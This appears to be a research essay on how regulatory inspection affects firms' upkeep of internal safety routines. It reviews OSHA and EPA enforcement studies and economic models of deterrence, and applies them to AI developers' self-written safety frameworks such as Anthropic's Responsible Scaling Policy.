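# Do Firms Keep Up Internal Safety Processes Once Regulators Stop Inspecting?

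## Inspection, deterrence and what it means for a safety process to decay

Firms that run dangerous machines, handle toxic chemicals or prepare food have internal safety processes, such as maintenance schedules, hazard plans, temperature logs and tests before a product goes out. Their own staff carry these out and, because government inspectors visit only occasionally, are usually the only people who know whether the work was done. Researchers have studied for decades how inspections affect firms' conduct, mostly in factories. Their work bears on the harder question of what happens to these processes when inspections stop or were never likely. That question now also applies to AI, because the companies that build the most capable models have written their own safety processes and few outsiders can check whether they follow them.

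An older example is the mechanical power press, a machine that drives a die down onto sheet metal to cut or shape it. On some presses the operator feeds parts by hand, putting their fingers under the die, and depends on the press stopping when it should. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires the employer to test each press at least once a week. The test covers the clutch, the brake, and the two mechanisms that keep the press from making a second stroke on its own. If something is worn, the employer has to repair it before anyone runs the press again. Someone must sign and date a record of the repair, but nobody has to record the weekly test.

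Employers once had to record the weekly test as well. OSHA's *Record Requirements in the Mechanical Power Presses Standard* (2013) ended that duty, in a revision meant to save 613,600 hours of paperwork. OSHA said the old record had reminded employers to do the test, shown workers that the press was safe, and let its staff verify that the test had happened. It concluded that none of this needed a record, since employers still had a duty to test. But OSHA kept the record requirement for repairs. It explained in a footnote that an employer who found a fault during one of the fuller periodic checks, which must be recorded, could otherwise put off the repair until the next weekly test and leave no record of it. OSHA thus relied on employers to do the weekly test faithfully without a record, while recognizing that some might time repairs to avoid one.

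In research on enforcement, an inspection is a check by someone outside the firm who can see what the firm does and not only what it reports. The press standard uses the word differently, for the employer's weekly test. An OSHA officer who walks the shop floor, watches the press run and questions the maintenance worker is inspecting, while an official who reads a form the employer sent in is not. Inspection intensity covers how often inspectors come, how thoroughly they check and how well the firm can predict their visits. Inspection is credible when it is likely enough, and its consequences large enough, that the firm plans around it.

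Many workplaces have long gone without credible inspection. Gray and Scholz (1989), in *A Behavioral Approach to Compliance*, report that OSHA inspected 2.3% of plants in 1980, a rate of about one visit per plant every 43 years. OSHA inspected the large plants in their own sample more often, reaching about a quarter of them each year. Penalties were small compared with the cost of complying.

Such rare visits can still affect conduct in two ways. Specific deterrence is the change in a firm's conduct after an inspector has visited or penalised it. General deterrence is the change that comes from the prospect of inspection, or from seeing what happened to other firms. Gray and Scholz studied both with data on 6,842 manufacturing plants from 1979 to 1985. They measured specific deterrence by whether a plant had an inspection with a penalty that year. General deterrence depends on what managers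 expect, which no dataset records, so they used the enforcement rate in the plant's industry, the plant's size and its recent accidents to predict how likely OSHA was to penalise the plant and how heavily. They then checked whether accidents changed as the prediction changed. Accidents responded to both kinds of deterrence.

When an agency withdraws its inspectors, the two effects need not disappear together. The effect on a plant that was inspected fades slowly, if at all, because the plant still has the machine guard it bought afterwards and a manager who remembers the fine. General deterrence depends on whether firms expect inspections in the future, so it can persist until firms notice that the inspectors have gone, and then collapse quickly. Gray and Scholz suggested that a firm that responds to enforcement by changing its day-to-day operations might get a quick benefit that fades as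 managers turn to other things, while a firm that buys safer equipment might wait longer for a benefit that lasts.

They also warned against using their estimates to predict the effects of abolishing enforcement. They calculated the implied effect of a 100% cut, but only for comparison with other studies, and thought the figure was unlikely to capture what would happen if enforcement really dropped to zero. We can't learn much about ending inspections from a study of moderate increases or decreases in them.

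Decay, the weakening of a safety process over time, comes in three forms. The practice can stop: nobody tests the press any more. It can thin out, so that someone still goes round every week but gives the brake a glance instead of running it, skips the press that is busy with a rush order, and ticks the sheet anyway. Or the firm can loosen its written commitment. The manual that called for a weekly test now calls for a monthly one, and the practice matches the manual perfectly. (A factory cannot lawfully do this with OSHA's weekly test, but it can with any routine that goes beyond the law.)

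An inspector on site has a good chance of catching a routine that has stopped, and some chance of catching one that has thinned, if she knows the work. She can detect a loosened commitment without a visit by comparing the old document with the new one, but anyone who has only the new one will find the firm in full compliance.

Dropping a safety check can look like decay when the firm has replaced it with another safeguard. OSHA, for example, exempts a press from the weekly test if its control system and brake monitor meet the agency's requirements. Decay is also easy to miss, because a document can stay just as strict while the work it describes lapses. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of AI developers' published commitments, calls this decoupling, a term from the sociology of organisations for when an organisation separates the formal structure it displays from what its people do.

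### Judging a process by its outcomes

Researchers can rarely observe safety routines such as a weekly brake test directly. They usually infer how well firms keep up these routines from the number of injuries, tonnes of emissions or cases of food poisoning. This inference is imprecise because accidents have a large random component that no firm can remove, as Gray and Scholz point out, and are only indirectly related to compliance with the rules.

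Suppose a hypothetical shop skips its press tests, which doubles its yearly risk of a serious hand injury from 1 in 200 to 1 in 100. Over ten years it has about a 90% chance of no such injury, compared with 95% for a shop that does every test. Nobody could tell the two apart from their injury records. With a thousand shops of each kind, the difference starts to show, with about ten injuries a year in the shops that skip tests and five in the shops that do them. Studies of enforcement therefore need many plants, and they can support claims about averages but can't show whether any single firm has kept up its routine.

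The count also changes for reasons unrelated to safety work. Injuries fall when orders fall and people work fewer hours, and emissions fall with output. Under the press standard, employers report hand injuries to the authorities, so the measure depends partly on the diligence it is supposed to test. Even a real improvement can be hard to trace to its source. In *Inside the black box*, Mendeloff and Gray (2005) found that inspections reduce a wider range of injuries than the cited standard covers, and took this to suggest that a visit draws managers' attention to safety in general. If they are right, a drop in injuries after an inspection is evidence that something improved, but gives little indication of which routine did.

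A safety process can also be failing while a firm's injury figures improve. In March 2005 an accident at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the US Chemical Safety Board. The independent panel that examined BP afterwards concluded, in a statement quoted by CBS News, that the company "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that its refineries had the larger hazards under control. Personal injury rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and strains, which have little to do with whether a tower full of hydrocarbons is about to overflow. According to an advisory from the US Department of Energy (2007), the injury data had created "a false sense of confidence".

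### Safety frameworks at AI developers

A frontier AI safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. Zhu describes three parts. Capability thresholds mark the abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. Evaluations test whether a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the consequence is that the developer must guard the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to run it) more tightly, add safeguards against misuse, or hold back release or even further training. In the power press example, the evaluation is the weekly brake test, and the consequence is the rule that nobody runs the machine until someone has repaired it.

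Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the earliest of these policies in September 2023. It based its safety levels loosely on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and drew on a scheme that the testing group ARC Evals, now called METR, was developing (Anthropic, 2023). The company committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better training methods) and every three months regardless. It aimed to make the tests trigger early, with a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in compute, so that a model could not cross a threshold between tests. If a model came close to the next level before the matching security measures were in place, the company would pause training.

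Anthropic oversaw all this through its own governance. A member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, would report every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic had set up to help govern the company. The board would approve any change to the policy. ARC Evals had helped test an earlier model as a collaborator, but the policy gave outsiders no right to inspect. In its announcement, Anthropic (2023) likened the scheme to the testing that car and aircraft makers do before selling a product, though in aviation, at least, a public authority has to certify the result.

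The idea spread through a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish their own frameworks. Four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under the voluntary commitments, reproduced in the forum post *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, each company is to set thresholds for intolerable risk, state what it will do if a model meets them, and in the extreme not develop or deploy the model at all. The commitments on outside scrutiny are much weaker, since a company need only explain "how, if at all" governments, academics and others take part in assessing its risks and its adherence to its own framework. By December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development, so the full pattern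 of threshold, test and consequence was common but not universal.

The forms of decay carry over from the factory without much strain. Looking back on its first year under the policy, in an October 2024 entry on a page it still updates, Anthropic (2026) reported that its latest round of tests had finished three days late. Some of the tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. The revised policy lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. Anthropic judged the risk from these lapses minimal and argued that a longer interval would prevent rushed testing, which is a reasonable argument. Still, a test without the basic techniques is a thinned practice and a doubled interval is a looser commitment, whatever the merits, and outsiders know about the late and incomplete tests because the company chose to publish them. (Loosening is not peculiar to Anthropic: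 three quarters of the changes to existing commitments that Zhu traced across the industry weakened or removed something.)

Outcomes can't show whether an AI developer is keeping up its safety tests. Anthropic's policy is about events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and no such event has occurred, so a developer that had quietly stopped testing would have the same record as one that runs every test.

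### Inspectors withdrawn and inspectors never sent

A factory that loses its inspectors developed some of its safety practices under inspection. For example, it bought a machine guard after a citation, and its maintenance worker learned to test the brake when an inspector might ask about it. Once inspections stop, researchers can compare the factory with its own record from the inspected years, or with similar factories where inspections continued. They can make neither comparison for AI frameworks, because developers wrote them when no inspector existed. The frameworks therefore have no inspected level from which to decline and no specific deterrence that could wear off.

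General deterrence, by contrast, can influence a firm before anyone has the job of inspecting it, because a developer that expects a strict law within a few years has some reason to keep its processes in order now. Since 2023, framework documents have also gained legal force in the European Union and California, as Zhu notes, and the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a section on external review of its risk reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* analyses the February 2026 rewrite that introduced those reports. It welcomes the added transparency but finds that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting, which is not inspection even when it is honest.

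Evidence from factories that lost their inspectors can show how much of a safety routine survives without outside checks, and for how long. Applied to AI, it could mislead in either direction. The factories began their uninspected years with equipment and habits that inspection had helped to build. AI developers have no equivalent, so their processes may decay faster. But some factory routines existed only to satisfy inspectors, whereas a company that drafted its own framework presumably believed in a good part of it and may keep to it for that reason.

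Voluntary programmes, in which firms promise more than the law requires, are closer to what AI developers have done. They can show whether firms keep promises that nobody ever had the power to check. But firms choose whether to join, and those that do may be the ones that would have behaved well anyway. A chemical company in such a programme also usually has a regulator visiting for other reasons, while the AI developers of 2023 had nothing comparable.

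## Why the prospect of inspection changes what a firm does

Economists usually start by treating a fine like any other cost of doing business, an approach that goes back to Gary Becker's 1968 work on crime. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000) sets out the version for regulated firms. A firm complies when p × F exceeds c, where p is the chance that the regulator catches and penalises a violation, F is the penalty and c is the cost of complying. The same condition applies to rules requiring brake tests or smokestack filters and to laws that fine AI developers.

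Suppose the weekly press tests cost a factory $5,000 a year in labour and lost production, after subtracting any savings from fewer injuries and breakdowns. Suppose also that any inspector who visits will discover skipped tests, though this is optimistic because the tests leave no record. If an inspector comes one year in four, about the rate for the large plants that Gray and Scholz studied, the fine has to exceed $20,000 for testing to save the factory money. At the 2.3% yearly inspection rate for all plants in 1980, it has to exceed about $217,000. A $2,000 fine would give an expected penalty of $500 a year at the higher rate and $46 at the lower one, so the factory would save money by skipping the tests.

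A regulator can raise p or F, but the effect depends on how many firms are close to the threshold. Doubling the $500 expected penalty would not change this factory's decision, but a neighbour whose tests cost $800 would start doing them. Regulators can't always impose a very large fine, because statutes often cap it and severe penalties that an agency rarely uses can look capricious. Firms also can't pay more than they own, and according to Heyes there is evidence that some US corporations put their riskiest work into subsidiaries with few assets.

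### More compliance than the fines explain

Real penalties are often far too small for the inequality to hold. Heyes reproduces figures that the economist Winston Harrington published in 1988 on environmental enforcement in US states. In an average year, Connecticut regulators issued notices for about 800 violations and imposed penalties in 21 cases, with an average penalty of $221. A firm that knew it had been caught could therefore expect to pay about $5.80. Yet firms appeared to comply most of the time, which economists call the Harrington paradox.

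Workplace safety presents a similar puzzle. In *If OSHA Is So Bad, Why is Compliance So Good?*, Weil (1996) studied individual workplaces' compliance with specific safety and health standards and found that OSHA had large effects on it despite the agency's "low regulatory profile". This is harder to explain than high compliance alone. Firms might follow a rule because it is cheap or sensible, but then a weak regulator should make little difference.

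Fewer firms may comply with environmental rules than records suggest, because agencies tend to count a firm as compliant until they can show otherwise. Heyes cites a 1979 estimate by the US General Accounting Office that only 3% of the sources listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were. A White House study found 65% of industrial sources in violation, but only 11% of the time. If the first estimate is right, there is little compliance beyond what financial incentives would predict, whereas the second implies that firms stayed within the limits most of the time with hardly any financial reason to.

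Some firms may comply because they think they should. Gray and Shadbegian (2005) note that researchers outside economics have emphasised social norms and company cultures that encourage compliance. Heyes points to statistical models of how honestly people and firms report to the authorities. These models typically still predict some reporting when every enforcement variable is set to zero. That prediction relies on the kind of extrapolation Gray and Scholz warned against, but it is consistent with some good conduct that does not depend on inspection. However, norms do not easily explain Weil's finding unless enforcement helps to sustain them.

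### Making a violation cost future scrutiny

Harrington also assumed that firms are self-interested, but he changed the regulator's strategy. In his model, the regulator sorts firms into two groups by their record and watches one group lightly and the other heavily. If an inspector catches a firm in the lightly watched group committing a violation, the regulator moves it to the heavily watched group. The firm can return only after an inspector finds it complying.

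Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model in a laboratory. One version of their experiment used these numbers, in experimental dollars:

| | Lightly watched group | Heavily watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying each period | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of inspection each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
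| Expected fine for violating | 10 | 150 |
| Result of an inspection | A violator moves to the heavily watched group | A complier has a 90% chance of moving back |

Complying costs more than the expected fine in both groups, so by the simple inequality, no firm should comply. But a firm that looks ahead also cares which group it will be in next period. The game had a 90% chance of continuing after each period, so a firm should discount the next period's costs by a tenth.

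The firm's cheapest plan is to violate the rules while lightly watched and comply while heavily watched. Its expected future costs are then about 600 if it starts in the lightly watched group and 877 if it starts in the heavily watched group, so being under heavy scrutiny costs it an extra 277.

In the heavily watched group, complying costs a firm 50 more this period than the expected fine. But it also gives the firm a 45% chance of moving back to the lightly watched group (a 50% chance of an inspection times a 90% chance of release). That chance is worth 0.9 × 0.45 × 277, or about 112, so the firm complies. In the lightly watched group, where firms have good records, a violation brings an expected fine of 10 and a 20% chance of transfer, which adds an expected cost of about 50. The total of 60 is well below the 200 that complying would cost, so the firm violates.

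A firm following this plan complies about 31% of the time, and the regulator inspects it in about 29% of periods. If the regulator instead kept every firm under heavy scrutiny permanently, it would have to inspect in 50% of periods and would get no compliance, because firms could no longer escape the scrutiny by complying. Economists call this effect leverage. It explains how small fines can produce some compliance, though 31% is far below the near-universal compliance in official records.

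A firm's incentive to comply depends heavily on its prospect of release from the heavily watched group. If passing an inspection gives it only a 10% chance of leaving that group, following the same plan from there costs about 1,737, while never complying costs 1,500, so the firm finds it cheaper never to comply.

The 114 students who played the firms in the experiment followed the incentives only loosely. With the numbers in the table, they complied 11% of the time under light scrutiny and 63% under heavy scrutiny, where the model predicts 0% and 100%. When Cason and Gangadharan cut the chance of release to 10%, the model predicted no compliance under heavy scrutiny, but the students still complied about half the time. A model in which people make mistakes less often when those mistakes cost them more fitted the results well, and risk aversion did not help explain them. Undergraduates playing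 for about $13 may behave differently from plant managers, but the experiment gives some reason to doubt that a whole industry would change its conduct at a precise threshold.

The field evidence that Cason and Gangadharan review broadly fits Harrington's model. Regulators inspected American pulp and paper mills more often for one or two quarters after finding a violation. At Canadian petroleum storage sites, inspections deterred later violations, but only slightly.

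Harrington assumed that firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that the result does not always hold without those assumptions. Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory Dealing*, offer another reason for leniency: an agency may tolerate a violation in one area to win compliance in another. Suppose a firm faces two rules that each cost 15 to follow, and the largest fine for breaking either is 10. If the agency punishes every violation, the firm breaks both rules and pays 20. If the agency agrees to ignore one violation as long as the firm follows the other rule, the firm accepts because it spends only 15. An outsider would see a regulator ignoring known violations and a firm complying for no obvious reason.

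### High priority violators

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses a version of Harrington's idea to enforce the Clean Air Act. It designates plants with serious or repeated violations as high priority violators, which brings more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for fixing the problems. A plant leaves this status only after it has resolved all its violations, including minor ones.

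*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes how this worked at a large oil refinery in Texas. In 2011, during work to make production more efficient, someone closed a valve that should have stayed open. Pressure built up in a pipeline, and benzene and other compounds leaked out. The refinery became a high priority violator. The next year it had a small release much like earlier ones, but the fine was double because of its status. More releases and enhanced fines followed until the refinery made two investments in pollution control and monitoring. In 2013 it returned to ordinary scrutiny.

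To estimate how much the escalation matters, Blundell and colleagues used records on 107,705 industrial plants from 2007 to 2013. Regulators classified plants as compliant in 95.6% of quarters. High priority violators made a large investment in pollution control in 17.5% of quarters, compared with 4.9% for ordinary violators. The researchers then built a model in which each plant weighs the cost of investing against the inspections, fines and status it can expect if it doesn't, and chose the costs that best fitted what plants did.

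For the most common type of plant in the model, about 44% of the total, an investment was as burdensome as a $450,000 fine, and a single inspection was as burdensome as a $37,400 fine, not counting any penalty that followed. If that is right, the threat of more inspections can influence a firm that has little to fear from fines. Plants differed widely, though, and the second most common type seemed to benefit from inspections.

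Blundell and colleagues used the model to simulate a system that fined ordinary and high priority violators in the same way and attached no other penalty to high priority status. With total fines unchanged, the damage from pollution rose by 164%, and the share of plants with high priority violations rose from 1.4% to about 31%. Keeping pollution at its original level instead required 519% more in fines. These figures are imprecise (the 31% has a standard error of 14 percentage points), but the direction of the effect is clear. Doubling the fines for high priority violators under the existing system reduced pollution damage by only 3.3%.

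The simulations varied the fines but not the inspection policy, so they don't show what plants would do if inspections stopped. The data also omit most small improvements in how people run a plant, a category that includes many internal safety processes. Since then, the EPA has also changed the system. In 2014 it narrowed the criteria for high priority status and dropped a public watch list of plants that were slow to fix their violations.

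### Inspection as a call on managers' attention

All these models assume that managers know the odds and respond to them. Gray and Scholz favoured a different account, in which managers can't attend to everything, so they concentrate on whatever seems most pressing. A plant may have a dangerous press because nobody has thought about it for a while. An inspection that finds serious problems comes as a surprise, and a fine makes the problems harder to ignore, so managers focus on safety for a time.

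Several of Gray and Scholz's results fit this account better than the expected-penalty model. In that model, raising the chance of a penalty by 10% should have the same effect as raising its size by 10%, but the two had different effects on accidents. A firm that already knows the odds should also learn little from an inspection, yet plants improved after being penalised, and some of the improvement was delayed. Injury rates also tended to correct themselves over a few years, as one would expect if a run of accidents draws managers' attention even without an inspection.

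The idea that firms calculate whether to comply could still explain some of this. An inspection may lead a firm to expect more inspections, as Mendeloff and Gray point out, and in Harrington's model a violation does lead to more. A firm that expects more inspections may try to comply with every OSHA standard, which could explain why an inspection also reduces injuries unrelated to the citation. But a calculating firm would have no reason to go beyond the standards.

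Yet in manufacturing plants with fewer than 250 workers in the 1990s, Mendeloff and Gray found that inspections had the largest effects on injuries from exertion, such as lifting and repetitive motion, which OSHA standards do not address. Inspections also had narrower effects, as citing the standard on protective equipment reduced the injuries that such equipment prevents. Attention and calculation probably both matter, and a manager alerted by an inspection can still work out what a repair costs.

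### What each account predicts when inspections end

Suppose an agency announces that its inspections will end on a particular date. In the expected-penalty model, the probability of a penalty, p, drops to zero on that date, and so does the expected penalty, p × F, however large the fine F is. The firm should then immediately stop every routine that costs more than it saves. It will probably keep its machine guards until they wear out, but it won't replace them.

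In Harrington's model, some firms stop complying even earlier. A heavily watched firm complies partly to earn lighter treatment later, and that reward disappears as the end of inspections approaches. With the numbers in the table, such a firm stops complying in the last period of inspections, when it still has a 50% chance of being inspected.

If inattention is the main problem, little changes at first when inspections end. The worker who tests the brake every Monday still tests it the next Monday. But managers gradually turn to late orders and staff shortages, the worker retires, and no inspector comes to raise the subject again. Plants that were inspected recently should hold out longest. *Do OSHA Inspections Reduce Injuries?* (Gray and Scholz) reports that injuries fell by 22% over the few years after an inspection that led to a penalty, so the effect of a visit can at least outlast the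 year of the visit. Accidents can also renew managers' attention, but this helps little with hazards that rarely cause smaller accidents before a disaster.

Firms guided by norms should change the least at first. Heyes cites work suggesting that people comply more readily when those around them do, so if a few firms drop their routines, others might eventually become less committed to theirs.

These accounts are harder to tell apart when an agency withdraws quietly. A plant that is normally inspected once in 43 years has a 79% chance of going ten years without a visit even if nothing has changed, so its managers learn almost nothing from such a gap. A large plant with a one-in-four chance of inspection each year has only a 6% chance of a ten-year gap, so its managers should become suspicious much sooner. A calculating firm that doesn't know inspections have ended may therefore keep up its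 routines for years, just as an inattentive one would. Firms that knew inspections had ended provide the best evidence. If their routines collapsed immediately, they had probably kept them up out of calculation, and if the routines faded with the time since the last visit, attention is the better explanation.

### Random visits and fixed dates

A regulator with a limited number of inspections also has to decide how predictable to make them. Surprise inspections can fail to deter violations when each firm faces only a small chance of being inspected. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, analyzes this problem using police and speeding drivers, and the same reasoning applies to a factory.

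Suppose a factory has ten safety routines that each cost $1,000, and an inspector has time to check only one. If she chooses at random and the fine for a skipped routine is $20,000, the expected penalty for skipping each routine is $2,000, so the factory does all ten. If the fine is only $5,000, the expected penalty falls to $500 and the factory does none. The inspector would then do better to announce which routine she will check, because the factory will do that one, though it will skip the other nine. Announced checks are therefore the better choice unless the regulator can carry out enough random ones to make skipping a routine cost more than doing it.

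Police sometimes compensate for thin coverage with crackdowns, short periods of intense surveillance. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that random crackdowns can be part of the best strategy for a variety of police objectives, and finds support for the theory in Belgian traffic data.

Fixed inspection dates also let firms time their effort, working hard just before a review and relaxing straight after it. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, call this window dressing. Internal safety processes are especially vulnerable to it because they consist largely of repeated work, such as the weekly brake test.

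Varas and colleagues study a firm that cares about its reputation for quality and a regulator that wants both to keep the firm working hard and to know how good its quality is. If the regulator mainly needs to motivate the firm, it should inspect at random, with the same chance of a visit at every moment. If it mainly needs information, regular reviews are better, because a random visit may come too soon after the last one to reveal much that is new. Scheduled reviews therefore suit firms that care about quality for their own reasons, in settings where an undiscovered fault could be disastrous. Varas and colleagues cite as an example US aviation rules, which require certain aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours.

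When the regulator needs both, the best policy in their model gives each firm a break after an inspection. At the end of the break, the regulator inspects some firms and puts the rest in a pool from which it randomly picks firms to inspect. The break is short enough that the firm still has reason to work hard throughout, because the quality it builds now is likely to last until the next inspection.

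Frequent inspections can also encourage firms to become harder to inspect. A plant might set up clean areas that do no real work, so that an inspector taking samples is less likely to find the illegal outlet. It might also buy surrounding land to keep monitoring equipment at a distance. In Heyes's 1993 model, more frequent visits push firms towards this kind of concealment, while more thorough visits push them towards equipment that is easier to check. He concluded that regulators should make fewer and deeper inspections than the standard theory recommends. Because firms replace equipment slowly, frequent visits may work at first and lose their effect over the years, even if the inspectors keep coming.

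## What one inspection changes and how long the change lasts

A visit from an inspector should make a plant safer for a while, whether managers calculate the odds of a fine or just forget about safety until someone reminds them. Researchers have tried to measure how much safer, and for how long, by tracking injuries after inspections. This is difficult because inspectors tend to visit plants where someone has recently been hurt or has complained. Because these plants start with more injuries than others, inspections can look harmful. Injuries at these plants also tend to fall after a bad year whatever anyone does, which can make inspections look more effective than they are.

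### Random inspections in California

From 1996 to 2006, California's state safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 eligible ones that the agency had not chosen. They matched each inspected workplace with one in the same industry and region, taking the closest in size when there were several candidates. All were single-site firms with at least ten employees.

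Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison firms, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Both estimates are quite uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals (converted from the published logarithmic scale) of about 2% to 16% for injuries and about 8% to 40% for costs.

The researchers counted workers' compensation claims instead of using employers' OSHA injury logs. In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) explained that inspectors often find these logs incomplete and order employers to keep better ones. A plant can therefore record more injuries after an inspection even if fewer people are getting hurt. In the late 1980s, after OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records, reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants more than doubled. Inspections don't change the incentives for recording compensation claims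 in the same way.

Compensation claims also miss some injuries. A report in the online safety library eLCOSH estimated that the true number of US work injuries and illnesses in 2013 was two to three times the 3.8 million that employers reported. But if two groups of firms each report half their injuries, the percentage difference between them is still correct. The comparison goes wrong only if inspections change the share of injuries that firms report.

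Levine told Congress there was evidence that the declines in injuries lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. A summary published by Capital & Main gives at least four years after the inspection, which agrees if the five years include the year of the visit. Injuries therefore showed no sign of returning to their old level, but the study is too small to rule out a slow decay in the effect. The confidence interval for the average effect comes close to zero, and the estimate for any single year must be even less certain. The data could not easily distinguish a steady 9% reduction from one that began at 12% and shrank to 6%.

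Levine described the study as a randomised controlled trial, but a review by the US Department of Labor classified it as nonexperimental and rated its causal evidence "moderate". Cal/OSHA chose the inspected firms at random, but the researchers didn't know the full list it had drawn them from, so they had to build the comparison group themselves. That group may include firms that the agency selected but inspectors decided not to visit. The two groups had similar injury trends before the inspections, so this is probably a modest problem.

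### Inspections that led to a penalty

The plants that Gray and Scholz followed from 1979 to 1985 were much larger, with an average of 523 workers. Their model estimates the *change* in a plant's injuries each year. After an inspection with a penalty, they found clear falls in the first and second years. In the third year, the estimated change was still downward but too small to distinguish from zero. If the benefit had worn off by then, injuries would have risen again. Gray and Scholz looked only at the first three years after an inspection, so their result doesn't establish when the effect ends.

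Gray and Mendeloff (2002), in *The Declining Effects of OSHA Inspections on Manufacturing Injuries*, ran a simpler version of the model on the same data. Injuries fell by about 5.8% in the year of the penalty, 4.6% and 4.8% in the next two years, and 0.5% in the third year after it. Gray and Scholz thought this kind of pattern was most like what would happen if a firm bought safer equipment and kept the benefit. They could not have detected a rebound in the fourth or fifth year.

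Since OSHA chose many of these plants for their injury records, Gray and Scholz also had to allow for improvements that would have happened anyway. By their estimate, if a plant had ten more injuries than expected in one year, about five of the extra injuries would disappear the next year, three more the year after and one in the third year. Their model estimates this recovery separately, so the estimated effect of inspections doesn't include it. Selecting plants at random is still safer, because OSHA may have chosen plants for reasons the model leaves out.

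The effect of a penalty then seems to have shrunk. Gray and Mendeloff applied their model to two later periods and found that a penalised inspection reduced injuries by about 15% in 1979–85, 8% in 1987–91 and 1% in 1992–98. The last figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A version that treats any penalty in the past four years as a single event gives 19.2%, 12.0% and 1.2%. Another, which adjusts for OSHA having picked plants where injuries were rising, gives about 22%, 15% and 7%. The later journal article's figures also differ from the working paper's, so accounts of the result vary, but the decline is steep in every version.

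Gray and Mendeloff could only partly explain the decline. Large plants, where inspections did less, made up more of the later data, but the effect also shrank within nearly every group of plants they examined. Employers had begun giving injured workers lighter duties instead of sending them home, and penalties had never reduced injuries of that kind. This shift accounts arithmetically for over a third of the decline, but nobody knows why inspections fail to prevent those injuries. Rising workers' compensation costs may also have pushed employers to fix hazards before an inspector arrived. Mendeloff and Gray report that in the 1990s penalties still prevented injuries at smaller plants, but not at those with more than 250 workers.

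Haviland, Burns and colleagues (2012), in *A new estimate of the impact of OSHA inspections*, found a large effect again in Pennsylvania between 1998 and 2005. They linked compensation claims at single-site manufacturing firms to OSHA's inspection records. Inspections with penalties reduced injuries by an average of 19–24% a year over the next two years. They found no such effect at workplaces with fewer than 20 or more than 250 employees.

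The evidence that the Pennsylvania benefit then disappeared is weaker. It comes from a summary by a law firm, Shollenberger Januzzi & Wolfe (2012), which reports that injury rates generally returned to their previous level after two years. According to the summary, the study didn't examine why, but a co-author suspected that workers slipped back into old habits or that new equipment and processes brought unfamiliar hazards. In the second case, the plant may have kept every improvement it made after the inspection and still had more injuries, because the inspection didn't cover the new hazards.

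Neither Gray and Mendeloff nor Haviland and colleagues found a measurable effect from inspections without penalties. This doesn't prove that the fine itself makes inspections work. In Gray and Mendeloff's data, inspectors who cited a serious violation almost always imposed a penalty, so most plants without one had little to fix. Also, in many of the visits without a penalty in the early 1980s, the inspector only checked the plant's injury records and left because its injury rate was below the manufacturing average. To isolate the effect of the fine, an agency would have to waive fines at random among plants with similar violations.

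### A national cutoff and a national lottery

In 1999 OSHA started Site-Specific Targeting, a programme that sent inspectors to workplaces with high injury rates. OSHA used an annual survey of 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces to put the roughly 3,500 with the highest rates on a primary list and about 7,000 more on a secondary list. The programme gave researchers two ways to separate the effect of an inspection from the reasons a workplace was inspected.

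*The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2017) compares workplaces just above and just below the cutoff for the primary list. The two groups had almost the same injury record, but those above the cutoff were 22.7 percentage points more likely to be inspected under the programme. Any sudden difference in later injuries at the cutoff should therefore come from the extra inspections. Dividing that difference by 0.227 gives the effect of one inspection.

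Li and Singleton found about 1.8 fewer injuries and illnesses leading to days off work, restricted duties or a job transfer per 100 full-time workers in the first calendar year after the inspection cycle, a reduction of roughly 20%. One and two years later, they found no reduction, though their margins of error were wide enough to include a substantial one. They also found no clear effect on the total number of recorded cases. They suggest that injuries may have become milder, so that a worker who would have needed restricted duties needed only medical treatment. The pattern would be similar if employers had classified the same injuries differently.

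In their data, the average rate among all workplaces above the cutoff fell from 19.1 to 9.5 cases per 100 workers over four years, even though planned inspections reached only about 30% of them. Most of that improvement had nothing to do with an inspector's visit, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated the effect of inspections.

*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) uses a lottery within the same programme. When a local OSHA office couldn't visit every workplace on its list, software picked some of them at random. The paper estimates that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries (those that keep someone away from work) over the next five years, a 9% reduction.

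The lottery did not fully determine which workplaces OSHA inspected. In their online appendix, Johnson and colleagues report that by the fourth year after the draw, OSHA had inspected 78% of the workplaces it drew and 28% of those it did not. Being drawn reduced serious injuries by about 3.5%, so an actual inspection must have reduced them by more, though how much more depends on how one adjusts for the difference between being drawn and being inspected.

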